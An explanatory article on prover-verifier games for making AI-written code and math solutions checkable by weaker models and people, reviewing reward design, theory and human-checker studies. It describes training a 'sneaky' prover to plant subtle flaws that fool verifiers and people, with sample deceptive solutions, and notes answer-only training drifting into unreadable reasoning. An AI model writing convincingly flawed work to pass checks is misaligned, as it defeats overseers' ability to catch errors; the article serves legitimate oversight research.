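# Training AI to write code that weaker models can understand: does it help human readers?

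## What is legible code, and why let a weaker model judge it?

Legibility is how easily and reliably a given reader can understand code, or a worked solution to another kind of problem, well enough to spot its errors. Language models now write much of the new code at some large software companies, and developers mostly train them to produce programs that run correctly, whether or not a person could follow them. One proposed remedy adds a weaker model to the training. The stronger model, called the writer model, produces code that the weaker one, called the model reader, must use for a task such as judging whether the code is correct. The writer model earns more reward when the model reader succeeds. The hope is that if a weak model can understand the code, a person can too. The idea comes from a 2024 OpenAI experiment on grade-school mathematics, in which solutions that a small model could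 check also stayed easy for people to check under time pressure. Programs are longer than grade-school solutions and people use them differently, so it is unclear whether the result carries over to code.

### What the reward measures

Developers first train a code model to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of existing writing. Much of that writing is code by human programmers, so the model learns to imitate their habits. The developers then use reinforcement learning. They give the model a programming task, let it write many attempts, and compute a score for each one, called the reward. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. After enough rounds, the model writes whatever tends to score well. This process doesn't protect qualities of the code that have no effect on the reward, so they can drift.

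When a model is trained to write code, its reward mostly comes from running the program. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 and advises developers to base the reward on execution wherever a program can run. The program has to compile and then pass unit tests, each of which supplies an input and compares the program's output with the right one. Tests take little compute, are deterministic, and don't depend on any model's taste. Developers can also hold some back as hidden tests, which the writer model never sees and which decide whether a program counts as correct.

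Readability plays a much smaller role in this work. Masud and colleagues sort the field into ten task families, from writing new programs to finding security holes, and list no learned preference, including one for readable code, as the primary reward for any of them. They note that a program can behave correctly and still be hard to understand. When readability is considered, a scoring model fitted to human or machine preferences rates the code.

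Two short Python functions, both meant to report whether a year is a leap year, show how little passing tests can have to do with being readable.

```python
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year % 4 == 0

def f(y):
    return (y & (3 if y % 25 else 15)) == 0
```

The function `is_leap_year` checks whether the year is divisible by four. It is right for 2023, 2024 and 2000 but wrong for 1900, because century years are leap years only when they are divisible by 400. The function `f` uses a trick with binary digits and is right for every year in the modern calendar. If the hidden tests include 1900, a reward that counts passed tests is higher for `f` than for `is_leap_year`. A correct version that spelled out the calendar rule in plain steps would earn the same score as `f`, so the reward gives the writer model no reason to prefer the plain version.

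### Tidy, understood, and safe to check

People use "readable" to mean at least three different things, and the leap-year functions show how they differ. The first is that the code looks tidy, with sensible names, regular spacing, and perhaps a comment at the top. A formatting tool can do much of this regardless of what the program does. The second is that a reader can understand the code, meaning they can trace what happens to an input, say what the program is for, or change it without breaking it. The third is that a reader can catch the errors in it.

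`is_leap_year` is tidy, and a beginner can follow every step. Many readers would still approve it because nothing in the code shows that a step is missing. The helpful name may even make the error harder to notice, since a reader who trusts the name has less reason to check the line below it.

In this literature, legibility means that a reader can catch errors. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI paper on mathematics, calls an output legible when people or another trusted system can understand it well enough to spot any error. It compares this to the way courts publish written opinions so that others can examine the grounds of a decision. It also distinguishes legibility from explainability, which is an account of how the model arrived at its output. A program is therefore legible if a reader can check it, even if nobody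 understands the process that produced it.

The legibility of code depends on the reader. `f` is easy to read for a programmer who works with binary arithmetic every day and opaque to most others. Legibility also depends on what the reader is trying to do. Kirchner and colleagues list tracing the execution, finding bugs and summarising the program's goal, and they describe their own measure, how accurately people judge a solution's correctness under a time limit, as only one of many. Someone could summarise `is_leap_year` perfectly and miss its bug. Anyone claiming that a method makes code "more legible" therefore needs to specify the reader and the task.

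### Why a weaker model might stand in for people

The most direct approach would be to pay programmers to read the code and reward the writer model when they understand it, but a training run can produce too many programs for this. If a run produces a million programs and a careful reader needs five minutes for each, reading them all would take about 83,000 hours, or about forty years of full-time work. Most qualified programmers also have other jobs, and as the writer model improves, fewer people can judge its harder programs at all.

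Kirchner and colleagues give three reasons for using small language models as a proxy for human readers. First, developers already use language models to help judge the output of other models, which scales better than human labour alone. A small model can read a million programs, then read them again the next day with slightly different instructions. Second, experimenters can set the capability gap, the difference in size or skill between the model that writes the code and the model that reads it, and watch how legibility changes with it. Third, when AI systems become more capable than the people who supervise them, work that a less capable model can verify may be at least somewhat easier for people to verify too.

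The model standing in for a human reader should be weaker than the writer model. A reader of equal ability could understand nearly anything the writer model produced, so its success would put little pressure on the writer model to be clear. It might also solve the problem itself and ignore the code. Kirchner and colleagues assume a verifier that cannot produce a solution without the prover's help, however much data it has. Such a verifier has to rely on the text it is given, and it fails if that text is muddled. People reviewing code from a more skilled model are in roughly the same position, and the analogy rests entirely on this similarity. How good the analogy is remains an empirical question, because a small model's weaknesses may differ from a programmer's.

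### Scoring what the reader does

A developer could easily misuse the weak model by asking it to rate a program's readability from one to ten and using the rating as the reward. The rating would be an opinion, and nothing outside the model could show it to be mistaken. If the weak model gives higher ratings to code with long names and a comment on every line, the writer model will learn to supply them, whether or not they help anyone.

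This method scores the model reader's performance. The developer gives the reader a program and a question whose answer can be established independently, usually by running the program, and the writer model earns reward when the reader answers correctly. A rater asked for an opinion of `is_leap_year` would probably score it highly because of its name. But a model reader that knows the calendar and relies on the name will predict that the function returns "false" for 1900, when it returns "true". The writer model then loses its reward because of a real defect in the code.

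A model reader's verdict that a program is correct counts as a measure of performance rather than an opinion, because hidden tests can check it. Its output predictions and its repairs of planted bugs can also be checked against an answer key that it did not write.

Performance scoring removes the influence of the rater's taste, but the score still depends on the rater's abilities and blind spots. Masud and colleagues distinguish between rewards from deterministic tools and rewards from learned evaluators, which depend on a particular model and may drift as models change. Scoring a model reader's performance has features of both. Execution supplies the correct answers, but the score measures how well a particular model can work with the code.

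Industry assessments of AI-written code often mix the two kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the company uses its own Claude models, describes good code as code that works and that another engineer can understand and build on. As evidence that the code works, Anthropic reports measurements, such as how often staff have to correct Claude or take over from it. As evidence that engineers can understand it, the company reports that many staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, without full consensus. These opinions are informed and may well be right, but they don't test whether an engineer who opens the code can find the bug in it.

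### Why it matters now

The share of code written by AI has grown quickly. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in *Cloud Next ‘26* that 75% of the company's new code was AI-generated and approved by engineers in April 2026, up from 25% in October 2024 according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. Anthropic attributed more than 80% of the lines it merged into its codebase in May 2026 to Claude. By September, Claude's share was above 90% of contributions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, a report on the company's filing for a stock-market listing. These are the companies' own figures. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing doesn't define "contribution" and that Anthropic concedes no outside party has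 verified several of its internal metrics, so the rise from 80% to 90% may partly reflect a change in what the company counted. Even if the figures are greatly inflated, AI writes most of the new code at both companies.

People are left to direct and review, and review does not speed up by itself. Anthropic says human code review has become a new bottleneck. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that the team behind Claude Code, the company's programming agent, even claims that nobody keeps a complete mental model of its codebase.

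In *Farewell to human readable code* (MIT CSAIL, 2026), Nir Shavit, a professor of computer science at MIT, expects human understanding of code to decline much further and thinks programmers should let it go. Today's models write code that looks familiar, he says, because they learned from code that people wrote. Chess and Go programs also began by imitating human players, then trained by playing against themselves, and ended up making moves that grandmasters struggle to explain. Shavit expects that once models train to optimise, they will similarly find code constructs that "work well and read terribly". He thinks programs will become "algorithmic objects", whose behaviour people can test but whose inner workings they mostly can't understand. He sees little loss in this, since the AI that wrote a program can always come back to analyse or modify it.

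The forecast depends on what the reward measures. Self-play rewarded winning and did not penalise moves that no one could explain, and a reward that counts only passed tests treats code the same way. Kirchner and colleagues saw this effect in mathematics, where optimising only for right answers produced solutions that people found hard to evaluate under time pressure. But developers choose the reward, and if part of it depends on how well a reader can use the code, the same optimisation favours whatever code that reader can use.

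Shavit's further claim, that nobody will need to read the code, is harder to accept. A reader's comment beneath the essay compares the change to the move away from assembly language, which almost no one writes any more. But a compiler follows fixed rules to translate a program that people can still read, whereas a request in English leaves most of the program's behaviour open. Shavit says AI tools will establish correctness and safety. These tools are already useful, but Anthropic estimated in a retrospective analysis that automated review of every change would have caught only roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. Engineers had missed all of those bugs, so the estimate doesn't show that human review is better, but it does suggest that giving up human reading altogether would be premature. Asking the writer model to explain its own code is also weak reassurance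 if the worry is that it made a mistake or concealed one.

A writer model trained against a weaker model reader may learn to write clearer code, for example by replacing the binary trick in `f` with the calendar rule, one condition at a time. That would help a person as much as the small model. Or it may learn something that works only on the small model, such as a turn of phrase that the small model happens to associate with correct programs. Only the first case is transfer to people, meaning that the benefit reaches human readers too. The model reader's score goes up in both cases, so the reward can't distinguish them. To find out which has happened, someone has to give the code to programmers and see whether they catch more of its errors.

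## How does a prover-verifier game train a model to be checkable?

A prover-verifier game trains both the model that writes solutions, called the prover, and the model that judges whether they are correct, called the verifier. The verifier trains partly on solutions that a model wrote specifically to mislead it, which makes it harder for the prover to succeed by exploiting the verifier's quirks.

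### Learning to check by playing

The idea comes from interactive proofs, which computer scientists have studied since the 1980s. In these proofs, a trustworthy verifier with little computing power exchanges messages with a powerful prover that may be dishonest. Under the right checking rules, the prover can convince the verifier of true claims but has almost no chance of convincing it of false ones. Theorists normally work out those rules by hand. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) asked whether two neural networks could find such rules by playing against each other.

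Their game uses yes-or-no questions. The prover sends the verifier one message about the question, and the verifier answers. The verifier gets a reward for answering correctly, while the prover gets a reward when the verifier answers yes, even if the true answer is no. When the true answer is yes, both networks gain from good evidence. When it is no, the prover gains only by deceiving the verifier, which gives the verifier practice at resisting deception.

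In one toy task, the verifier has to decide whether a small grid of red and blue pixels contains a blue plus sign. It can see only part of the grid, so it relies on the prover to tell it where to look. Through training, without being programmed to do so, the prover learns to send the coordinates of the blue plus if there is one, or of the most convincing patch it can find if there isn't. The verifier likewise learns to look at that patch and decide.

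High accuracy during training would not show that the verifier had learned to check evidence, because it might instead be reacting to an accidental giveaway in the prover's messages, which Anil and colleagues call a "tell". To test for this, they froze the verifier and attacked it, either by training the prover further or by optimising the messages directly to produce a yes. On the plus-sign task, the verifier's precision (the share of its yes answers that are right) stayed at 0.99 or above. The same attacks completely defeated a verifier trained with a purely cooperative prover.

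The game works only if the players commit to their strategies in the right order. A strategy is a complete rule for responding to any question, in practice a network's weights. Anil and colleagues compared eight orderings, varying who commits first and when the question appears. If the verifier chooses its strategy after the question appears, it can adopt "always say yes" or "always say no", whichever is right for that question, without learning to check. If both players commit at the same time, they can get stuck with a verifier that ignores the prover, since neither gains by changing strategy alone.

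The game fails in a stranger way if the prover commits to a strategy first, because its best strategy can be to send uninformative messages. Suppose half the questions have the answer yes, and the prover's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the verifier assigns to yes. If the prover commits to sending honest messages, the verifier learns to read them and becomes certain of every no, which makes the penalty infinite. If it commits to sending the same message every time, the verifier can only assign 50% to yes, and the penalty is one bit per question.

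A verifier that commits first can avoid this by adopting a strict checking rule. It then answers no to vague messages even when the truth is yes, so the prover's best strategy is to give real evidence wherever it exists. Anil and colleagues prove that when the verifier commits first and the question appears afterwards, the stable outcomes of the game are exactly the reliable checking procedures.

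### Completeness and soundness

Mathematics problems and programming tasks have many possible answers, so Kirchner and colleagues have the prover write a whole solution instead of always arguing for yes. The verifier then judges whether the solution is correct. Call the problem *x* and the solution *z*. Let *c*(*x*, *z*) be 1 if the solution's final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The verifier's score *v*(*x*, *z*), between 0 and 1, estimates how likely the solution is to be correct. A prover π is checkable by the verifier *v* if two conditions hold.

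**Completeness:** the prover solves every problem correctly, and the verifier fully accepts every one of its solutions.

$$\forall x:\quad c(x, \pi(x)) = 1 \ \text{ and } \ v(x, \pi(x)) = 1$$

**Soundness:** no prover π′ from the same family of models *H* can get the verifier to accept a wrong solution.

$$\forall \pi' \in H,\ \forall x:\quad c(x, \pi'(x)) = 0 \ \Rightarrow\ v(x, \pi'(x)) = 0$$

The leap-year functions show how soundness and completeness differ. A verifier that accepts `is_leap_year`, which is wrong for 1900, isn't sound. A verifier that rejects the correct function `f` because it can't follow the binary trick may still meet both conditions, provided the prover submits a different correct version that the verifier accepts. Completeness covers only the solutions the prover submits. A cautious verifier can therefore reject whatever it can't follow, and the prover then has to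 write something else, which creates the pressure towards legibility.

A solution counts as correct if its final answer is right, so the game doesn't directly penalise reasoning errors that don't change the answer.

Kim and Lee (2026) argue in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that this version of completeness confuses checkability with correctness. A model might fail some hard problems and still give clear, checkable solutions to all the others, as one would expect of a real model. Their version requires only that the verifier accept the prover's solution whenever it is correct, and treats accuracy as a separate requirement. This lets them assign accuracy and checkability to two different models.

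Kirchner and colleagues require soundness only against provers from the same family because they want to know whether one system can trust another of a given size, design and training. A verifier that is sound in this sense might still accept a wrong solution from a larger model or a clever person. The researchers also don't expect neural networks to be perfect. In their experiments, completeness means that the prover has a high rate of correct solutions and the verifier accepts most of them, and soundness means that the verifier rarely accepts wrong solutions from provers that have had a limited amount of training in deception.

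### Theorem 1 and its assumptions

The theorem connects these two conditions to a game. One prover plays two roles, and its instructions tell it which. As the helpful prover *h* it should write correct solutions, and as the sneaky prover *s* it should write incorrect ones. In both roles it should convince the verifier. The verifier's payoff is highest when its scores match the truth for the solutions of both roles. The prover's payoff is

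$$R_P = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[r\big(v(x,h(x)),\, c(x,h(x))\big)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[r\big(v(x,s(x)),\, 1-c(x,s(x))\big)\big]$$

where 𝔼 denotes an average over problems. The function *r* takes the verifier's score and a number that is 1 if the solution fits the role and 0 if it doesn't. It has to satisfy two rules. Any solution that fits its role earns more than any solution that doesn't, whatever the verifier thinks of them. Among solutions that fit, a higher score from the verifier earns more.

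A Stackelberg equilibrium is a stable outcome of a game in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, anticipating that the other will respond as well as it can. In a verifier-leading equilibrium, the verifier commits to a way of judging solutions, taking into account the best attack the prover could mount against it. By Theorem 1, a verifier and a helpful prover form part of such an equilibrium exactly when they satisfy completeness and soundness.

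The proof runs in both directions. If the pair is complete and sound, the verifier makes no errors, so it can't improve. The helpful prover already earns the maximum reward. The sneaky prover can't gain either, because every wrong solution scores zero and its role doesn't allow correct ones. The outcome is therefore stable.

Now suppose the outcome is stable. As leader, the verifier could have chosen a strategy with no errors, so the one it chose must do equally well. If the helpful prover got a problem wrong, it could earn more by switching to a correct solution, which contradicts stability. Its solutions must therefore all be correct, and a verifier that makes no errors accepts them, which gives completeness. If some wrong solution scored above zero, the sneaky prover could earn more by submitting it, which is again a contradiction. So no such solution exists, and the verifier is sound.

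Real language models break several of the theorem's assumptions. The theorem allows the provers to be any fixed mapping from problems to solutions, and the proof relies on this whenever a prover switches to a better solution. But a language model samples its text at random, and its training may never lead it to the solution that would fool the verifier. The game could then be stable merely because the sneaky prover failed to find an existing flaw in the verifier.

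The proof also needs a verifier that can reach zero error. Kim and Lee prove a similar theorem and make this requirement explicit by pointing to a perfect classifier of solutions. In practice, though, the verifier is a small model that the experimenters chose because it is weak. The classical theory of interactive proofs makes a comparable assumption. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the theory models the verifier as an algorithm that executes every check exactly.

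Finally, training might never reach the equilibrium. Kirchner and colleagues have no formal guarantee of finding one efficiently with neural networks, and they aim for an approximate, local version. This weakens the result because training reduces the verifier's average error, while soundness concerns every case. A verifier that errs on one problem in a thousand has a low average error, but a prover can still fool it on that problem every time.

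Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, found a related weakness in the original game of Anil and colleagues. The proof for that game restricts the players to particular kinds of strategy. With those restrictions relaxed, Hammond and Adam-Day construct a problem in which reaching a verifier-leading equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid proof system. They restore the equivalence with a game that scores each player on its worst case instead of its average. However, minimising a worst-case loss from a finite set of examples is hard, so the new theorem describes what training should aim for more than how to achieve it.

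### One round of training

Kirchner and colleagues add 100,000 machine-written problems to a set of grade-school math problems, all with known answers. They randomly split the problems into two equal halves and train the verifier on one and the prover on the other, so the prover never tries to persuade the verifier about a problem the verifier saw in training. Training proceeds in rounds, and the verifier trains first in each.

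The verifier trains on a fixed number of solutions per problem, half of them correct and half incorrect. In the first round, they all come from the untrained prover, whose incorrect solutions contain only natural mistakes. In later rounds, solutions from the provers of earlier rounds replace some of these, with an equal share from each earlier round, so the training data includes deceptive solutions as well as natural mistakes.

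It learns by comparing pairs. Given a correct solution *z*⁺ and an incorrect solution *z*⁻ to the same problem, it should score the correct one higher. The score, now written *V*, can be any number, positive or negative, and the training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(V(x,z^{+}) - V(x,z^{-})\big) + \lambda\, V(x,z)^2$$

The function σ turns the gap between the scores into a probability that the verifier ranks the pair correctly. If the correct solution scores one point higher, the probability is 73% and the first term is about 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the probability is 27% and the first term is about 1.31. The first term depends only on the gap, so adding the same amount to every score for a problem would not change it. The second term, which has a small weight λ, stops the scores from drifting together by keeping them near zero.

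Next the verifier stays fixed while the prover trains. For each problem, the program picks the helpful or the sneaky role at random, and the prover writes a batch of solutions. In the sneaky role, the prover is told to include "a subtle flaw that changes the solution" and not to point it out. Software checks each final answer, the verifier scores each solution, and a formula combines the two results into a reward. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each update small, uses this reward to adjust the prover. A mild penalty discourages the prover from drifting far from its starting point. In the main experiment, this phase ends once the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones.

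Both models then go back to their initial weights. Only the mixture of solutions used to train the next verifier changes from round to round. The prover in round four keeps nothing it learned in round three, but the verifier has trained on examples of the tricks that worked in that round.

The alternation only loosely resembles the game in the theorem. The leader in that game would anticipate the prover's best response, but the verifier here learns from the responses of past provers, so it isn't prepared for new kinds of response from the next one. Hammond and Adam-Day describe methods that add this anticipation to training, but the exact version needs a calculation that is intractable for large models.

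OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a plain-language account of the experiment, gives an example of how the deceptions change during training. In the problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. A sneaky solution from round 1 gets Shawna's age right but then multiplies five by nine and gets 36. A sneaky solution from round 3 multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three, which makes Shawna 15 and her father 75. Its arithmetic is correct, so a reader has to go back to the wording of the problem to catch the error.

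Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training steps to make its wrong solutions convincing. Because every prover started from the same weights, this suggests that the verifiers were getting harder to fool. But one model played both the helpful and sneaky roles, so interference between them could also have slowed the deception. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate, purely sneaky provers against verifiers from different rounds, and these also generally took longer to fool later verifiers. The researchers acknowledge that this test covers only a few kinds of attack.

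### Two ways to reward the roles

The reward has to combine two things, whether a solution fits its role and how well it convinces the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues compared two role-based formulas (a third variant drops the roles and rewards convincingness alone). The one that worked best is Signed Relative Convincingness, or SRC. It first subtracts the average score of the batch from each solution's score, giving a relative score *V*′, and then sets

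$$R_{\text{SRC}} = \begin{cases} +V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role}\\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not}\\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

Correctness-Gated Convincingness (CGC) is simpler. A solution that fits its role receives the verifier's raw score *V*, and any other solution receives a fixed penalty of −2.

Suppose the prover writes four solutions to a problem, and the verifier scores them 2.0, 1.0, −0.5 and −1.5, for an average of 0.25. The solutions that scored 2.0 and −0.5 are correct. In training, each role would write its own batch, but applying both roles to the same four solutions makes the rewards easy to compare.

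| Solution | Verifier's score | Relative score | SRC, helpful | SRC, sneaky | CGC, helpful | CGC, sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 2.0 | 1.75 | 1.75 | −1.75 | 2.0 | −2 |
| B, wrong | 1.0 | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0.75 | −2 | 1.0 |
| C, correct | −0.5 | −0.75 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −2 |
| D, wrong | −1.5 | −1.75 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1.5 |

Under SRC, the helpful prover earns 1.75 for solution A, so it will write more solutions that are both correct and convincing. It loses 0.75 for B, which is convincing but wrong, and would lose more if B were more convincing. It loses 1 for C, even though C is correct, because the verifier scored C as less convincing than average. The helpful prover's solutions therefore have to be clear to the verifier as well as correct. D is wrong and unconvincing and also gets −1, so the reward doesn't distinguish an unconvincing correct solution from an unconvincing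 wrong one.

In the sneaky role, the prover gets a positive reward only for an incorrect solution that the verifier rates above the batch average. B is such a solution and gains 0.75. D is also incorrect, but it did not convince the verifier, so it loses 1 point. C is correct and unconvincing, and also loses 1 point. A loses the most, 1.75, because a correct and persuasive solution is the opposite of what the role requires.

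This reward breaks the theorem's rule that a solution that fits its role should always earn more than one that doesn't. In the helpful role, the correct solution C earns −1 while the wrong solution B earns −0.75. CGC follows the rule, apart from a mismatch in the range of the verifier's scores, and gives C −0.5 and B −2 in the same role. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately departed from the theory by prioritizing convincingness over fitting the role, because this made training converge better.

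Training worked less well under CGC than under SRC. The number of steps the sneaky prover needed to succeed should rise as the verifier improves, but under CGC it fell between rounds 1 and 3 and began to rise only from round 5. Within a round, the sneaky prover quickly learned to give wrong answers but took longer to make its solutions convincing. The rewards in the table may explain this. Under CGC, a sneaky prover that writes D instead of C improves its reward from −2 to −1.5 without convincing the verifier, while under SRC the same change does not affect its reward.

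Kirchner and colleagues suspect that this early gain leads the two roles to write in different styles. Most correct solutions in the verifier's later training data come from the helpful role and most incorrect ones from the sneaky role. If the roles also write differently, the verifier can do well by recognising the style instead of looking for errors. Anil and colleagues warned about this kind of "tell".

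To check, the researchers trained a very small model to predict which role had written a solution. They measured its accuracy with the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Under SRC, the area came close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last. Under CGC, the roles remained easy to tell apart throughout training. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it, because the experiment didn't vary style separately from the reward. The researchers also acknowledge that they may not have tuned CGC as well as possible.

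Kim and Lee reproduced the ordinary game outside the original lab, using openly available models with 7 billion parameters for the prover and 1.5 billion for the verifier. They replaced PPO with a related algorithm, and replaced the pairwise comparisons with a separate right-or-wrong judgment of each solution. They also rescaled the scores within each batch and gave the sneaky prover the correct answer, because training was too slow otherwise. Without the answer, a sneaky prover has to solve the problem, at least implicitly, to be sure of getting it wrong.

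As in the original experiment, the helpful prover's accuracy eventually began to fall during training. In round 4, the sneaky prover could not match the helpful prover's scores within eight passes over the data, and training stopped there. The verifier may have become robust by then, or the 7-billion-parameter prover may have been unable to find more ways to fool it.

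## Did training against a small verifier help people check solutions?

Kirchner and colleagues used paid contractors to test whether training against the small verifier also made solutions easier for people to check. They compared the game with a simpler method that rewards the prover only for correct answers.

### Rewarding only the right answer

This baseline used the game's reinforcement learning algorithm without the verifier. The prover became very good at grade-school problems, but its solutions grew longer because it solved a question several ways in one response. Late in training the text was largely unintelligible, although the final answers were still right. After about 8,000 training steps, the prover's accuracy fell sharply because its solutions reached the length limit.

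Contractors then judged solutions from the starting model and from the trained model after 3,000 and 7,000 steps. They reliably distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones when the starting model wrote them. They were slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions, making "nearly twice as many errors", according to OpenAI. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where checking is most needed.

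This can happen because a reward based only on final answers puts no limit on how far a model's reasoning can drift from human language, as Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*. In one of their examples, a small model trained on grade-school problems mixes up the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. Training a model to imitate example solutions does limit drift, because it penalises the model for straying from them.

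The proof shows that drift is possible, but not how much occurs in practice. In Sullivan and Koller's experiments, answer-only training caused more drift than imitation when the model had to learn a kind of reasoning it couldn't already produce. They also cite DeepSeek's report that R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, produced text that was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese. The OpenAI baseline therefore doesn't seem peculiar to one model. But odd language doesn't necessarily make people miss errors, and measuring missed errors requires human checkers.

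### What the contractors did

In the main campaign, 75 contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions from the end of each round, along with solutions from the baseline and the starting model. All the problems came from the test set, which the prover had not trained on. For each model and problem, the researchers looked for one correct and one incorrect solution. They left out problems whose 128 attempts were all right or all wrong, which was about a third of the problems in each round.

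The researchers randomly assigned each contractor equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each model, so someone who guessed or accepted everything would score about 50%. They excluded four contractors whose results they couldn't distinguish from guessing. They collected 15,983 judgments, more than 200 per person.

Contractors had 45 seconds to read a problem and a proposed solution and mark the solution true or false. They were told to judge the whole solution, be lenient about language, and guess if time ran out. They couldn't use a calculator or scratch paper. In the sample task, a container holds five animals, and the solution includes the statement that "the pink frog is a green toad". The mathematics is right, so the correct response is "true". Contractors were paid for completing tasks, never learned whether they had judged correctly, and worked for at most four hours,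 to limit practice and fatigue.

The incorrect solutions in this campaign were the helpful prover's own mistakes, so the campaign tested whether people notice unintentional errors, not whether they can detect deliberate deception. Kirchner and colleagues also average accuracy over correct and incorrect solutions. A higher average could mean that people caught more errors or that they wrongly rejected fewer correct solutions. Only the first is legibility in the sense of helping people spot errors.

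Leaving out the one-sided problems may also have affected the comparison between rounds. As the prover improved, the set of problems it got right only some of the time would have changed, so the contractors may have judged somewhat different problems in round 5 than in round 1. It is hard to tell which round this would favour.

### Back to where the model started

Over the rounds of training, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and took less time to judge them correctly. Kirchner and colleagues plot both trends but don't give the values. By the end, the helpful prover solved substantially more problems than the starting model, and people could check its solutions about as well. It still solved fewer than the baseline, and OpenAI says its gain in accuracy was about half as large.

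Accuracy rose over the rounds but only matched the starting level at the end, so solutions from the earlier rounds must have been harder to check than the starting model's. The helpful prover ended up more legible than the baseline but no more legible than the starting model.

The prover's solutions were already clear before the game began, at least partly because the researchers had lightly tuned it on clear mathematical text, including proofs and derivations written by people, as well as some of the grade-school training problems. The experiment shows that the game can preserve most of that clarity while the model gets better at mathematics. It doesn't show that the game can make a model's writing clearer than the human examples it learned from, or improve the clarity of a model that starts out unclear. The researchers repeated the training from a model without the mathematical tuning and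 saw similar training curves, but they did not report a human test of its solutions.

Preserving clarity may be enough for code, since a code model also starts by imitating human programmers. A developer who wants code that is more readable than what people typically write would need other evidence.

The advantage over the baseline is also hard to interpret. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that stopping the baseline's training earlier would have given a less accurate but more legible model, and they know of no principled way to choose the stopping point. The baseline trained for a fixed number of steps, while each round of the game ended when the sneaky prover succeeded. The most informative comparison would be between a baseline and a helpful prover that solve the same share of problems. If people still checked the helpful prover's solutions better, the improvement could be attributed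 to the verifier. Otherwise, part of the benefit may come from training less aggressively.

The main human result also comes from one prover-verifier pair, trained with the SRC reward. The researchers didn't test the CGC reward on people because training with it had gone worse. Another run with the same settings might produce solutions that people find easier or harder to check, and one run can't show how much results vary.

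### Solutions written to deceive

If the small verifier is a good stand-in for people, solutions that fool it should tend to fool people too. Kirchner and colleagues showed the sneaky prover's solutions to contractors, who labelled a fairly high share correctly, but that share fell over the training rounds. The sneaky prover had become better at misleading people, although it had trained only against the verifier.

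This result comes from an earlier pilot that the researchers call potentially flawed. Only 10 contractors took part, with one minute per solution. They judged the rounds in order over a month, so any change in the contractors would look like a difference between rounds. If they improved with practice, the pilot understates how much harder the later solutions were to judge, but if they grew tired or careless, that could account for the whole decline.

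Other evidence is also consistent with the flaws becoming subtler. The researchers asked GPT-4 to rate small portions of each sneaky solution. Over the rounds, the average rating rose while the lowest stayed very low, as expected if later solutions had a single bad step among sound ones. In one late example, two people split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and each gallon of paint covers 400 square feet. The solution divides 1,150 by 400, gets 3.25, and rounds up to four gallons. The correct result is 2.875, so they need only three. The rest of the solution follows logically from that error.

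However, some of what the sneaky prover learned evidently worked only on the verifier. Another solution from late in round 3 also scored highly with the verifier, even though it claims that "November has 11 days" when counting the days from November to February, an error most adults would notice at once.

The pilot also included solutions from the variant that rewards only convincingness. The verifier became somewhat more robust under that training, but contractors' accuracy didn't change significantly over three rounds. With 10 contractors, the pilot could easily have missed a modest improvement.

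### Follow-up studies

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the human test. The closest attempt is by Kim and Lee, who reran the game with small open models but left human experiments to future work. They found that solutions in their version became shorter and more structured over the rounds, but they didn't measure whether this made errors easier to find.

Most related work tests models rather than people as readers. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) collected about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models, gave weaker models progressively longer portions of each, and recorded how often the weaker models reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to write reasoning that was slightly less useful to weaker ones, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the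 12 but ranked 11th for usefulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking, the third most accurate, ranked first.

In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), Zhu, Truong and colleagues asked 19 undergraduates and three language models to judge the same answers to 40 competition-level problems. Sometimes the judges saw only the answer, and sometimes they also saw the solution that led to it. None of the solutions came from a model trained in a prover-verifier game.

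| Judges | Answer only | Answer and solution |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, answering directly | 55.0% | 84.8% |
| Undergraduates | 83.6% | 80.9% |

Seeing the solution helped the language models a lot but didn't help the students. The students got about four fewer judgments right out of 152, which is too small a drop to show that solutions hurt them. When the language models could reason briefly before judging, they were 85.0% accurate when they saw only the answer. This fits the reason for choosing a weak verifier, which has to rely on the solution's text.

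The contractors in the OpenAI campaign always saw a solution, so the results don't show how often they did the arithmetic in their heads and compared answers. The text must have mattered to some extent, because they did worse with the baseline's solutions. But a condition that gave them only the final answer would show how much the helpful prover's solutions added to what they could do without them.

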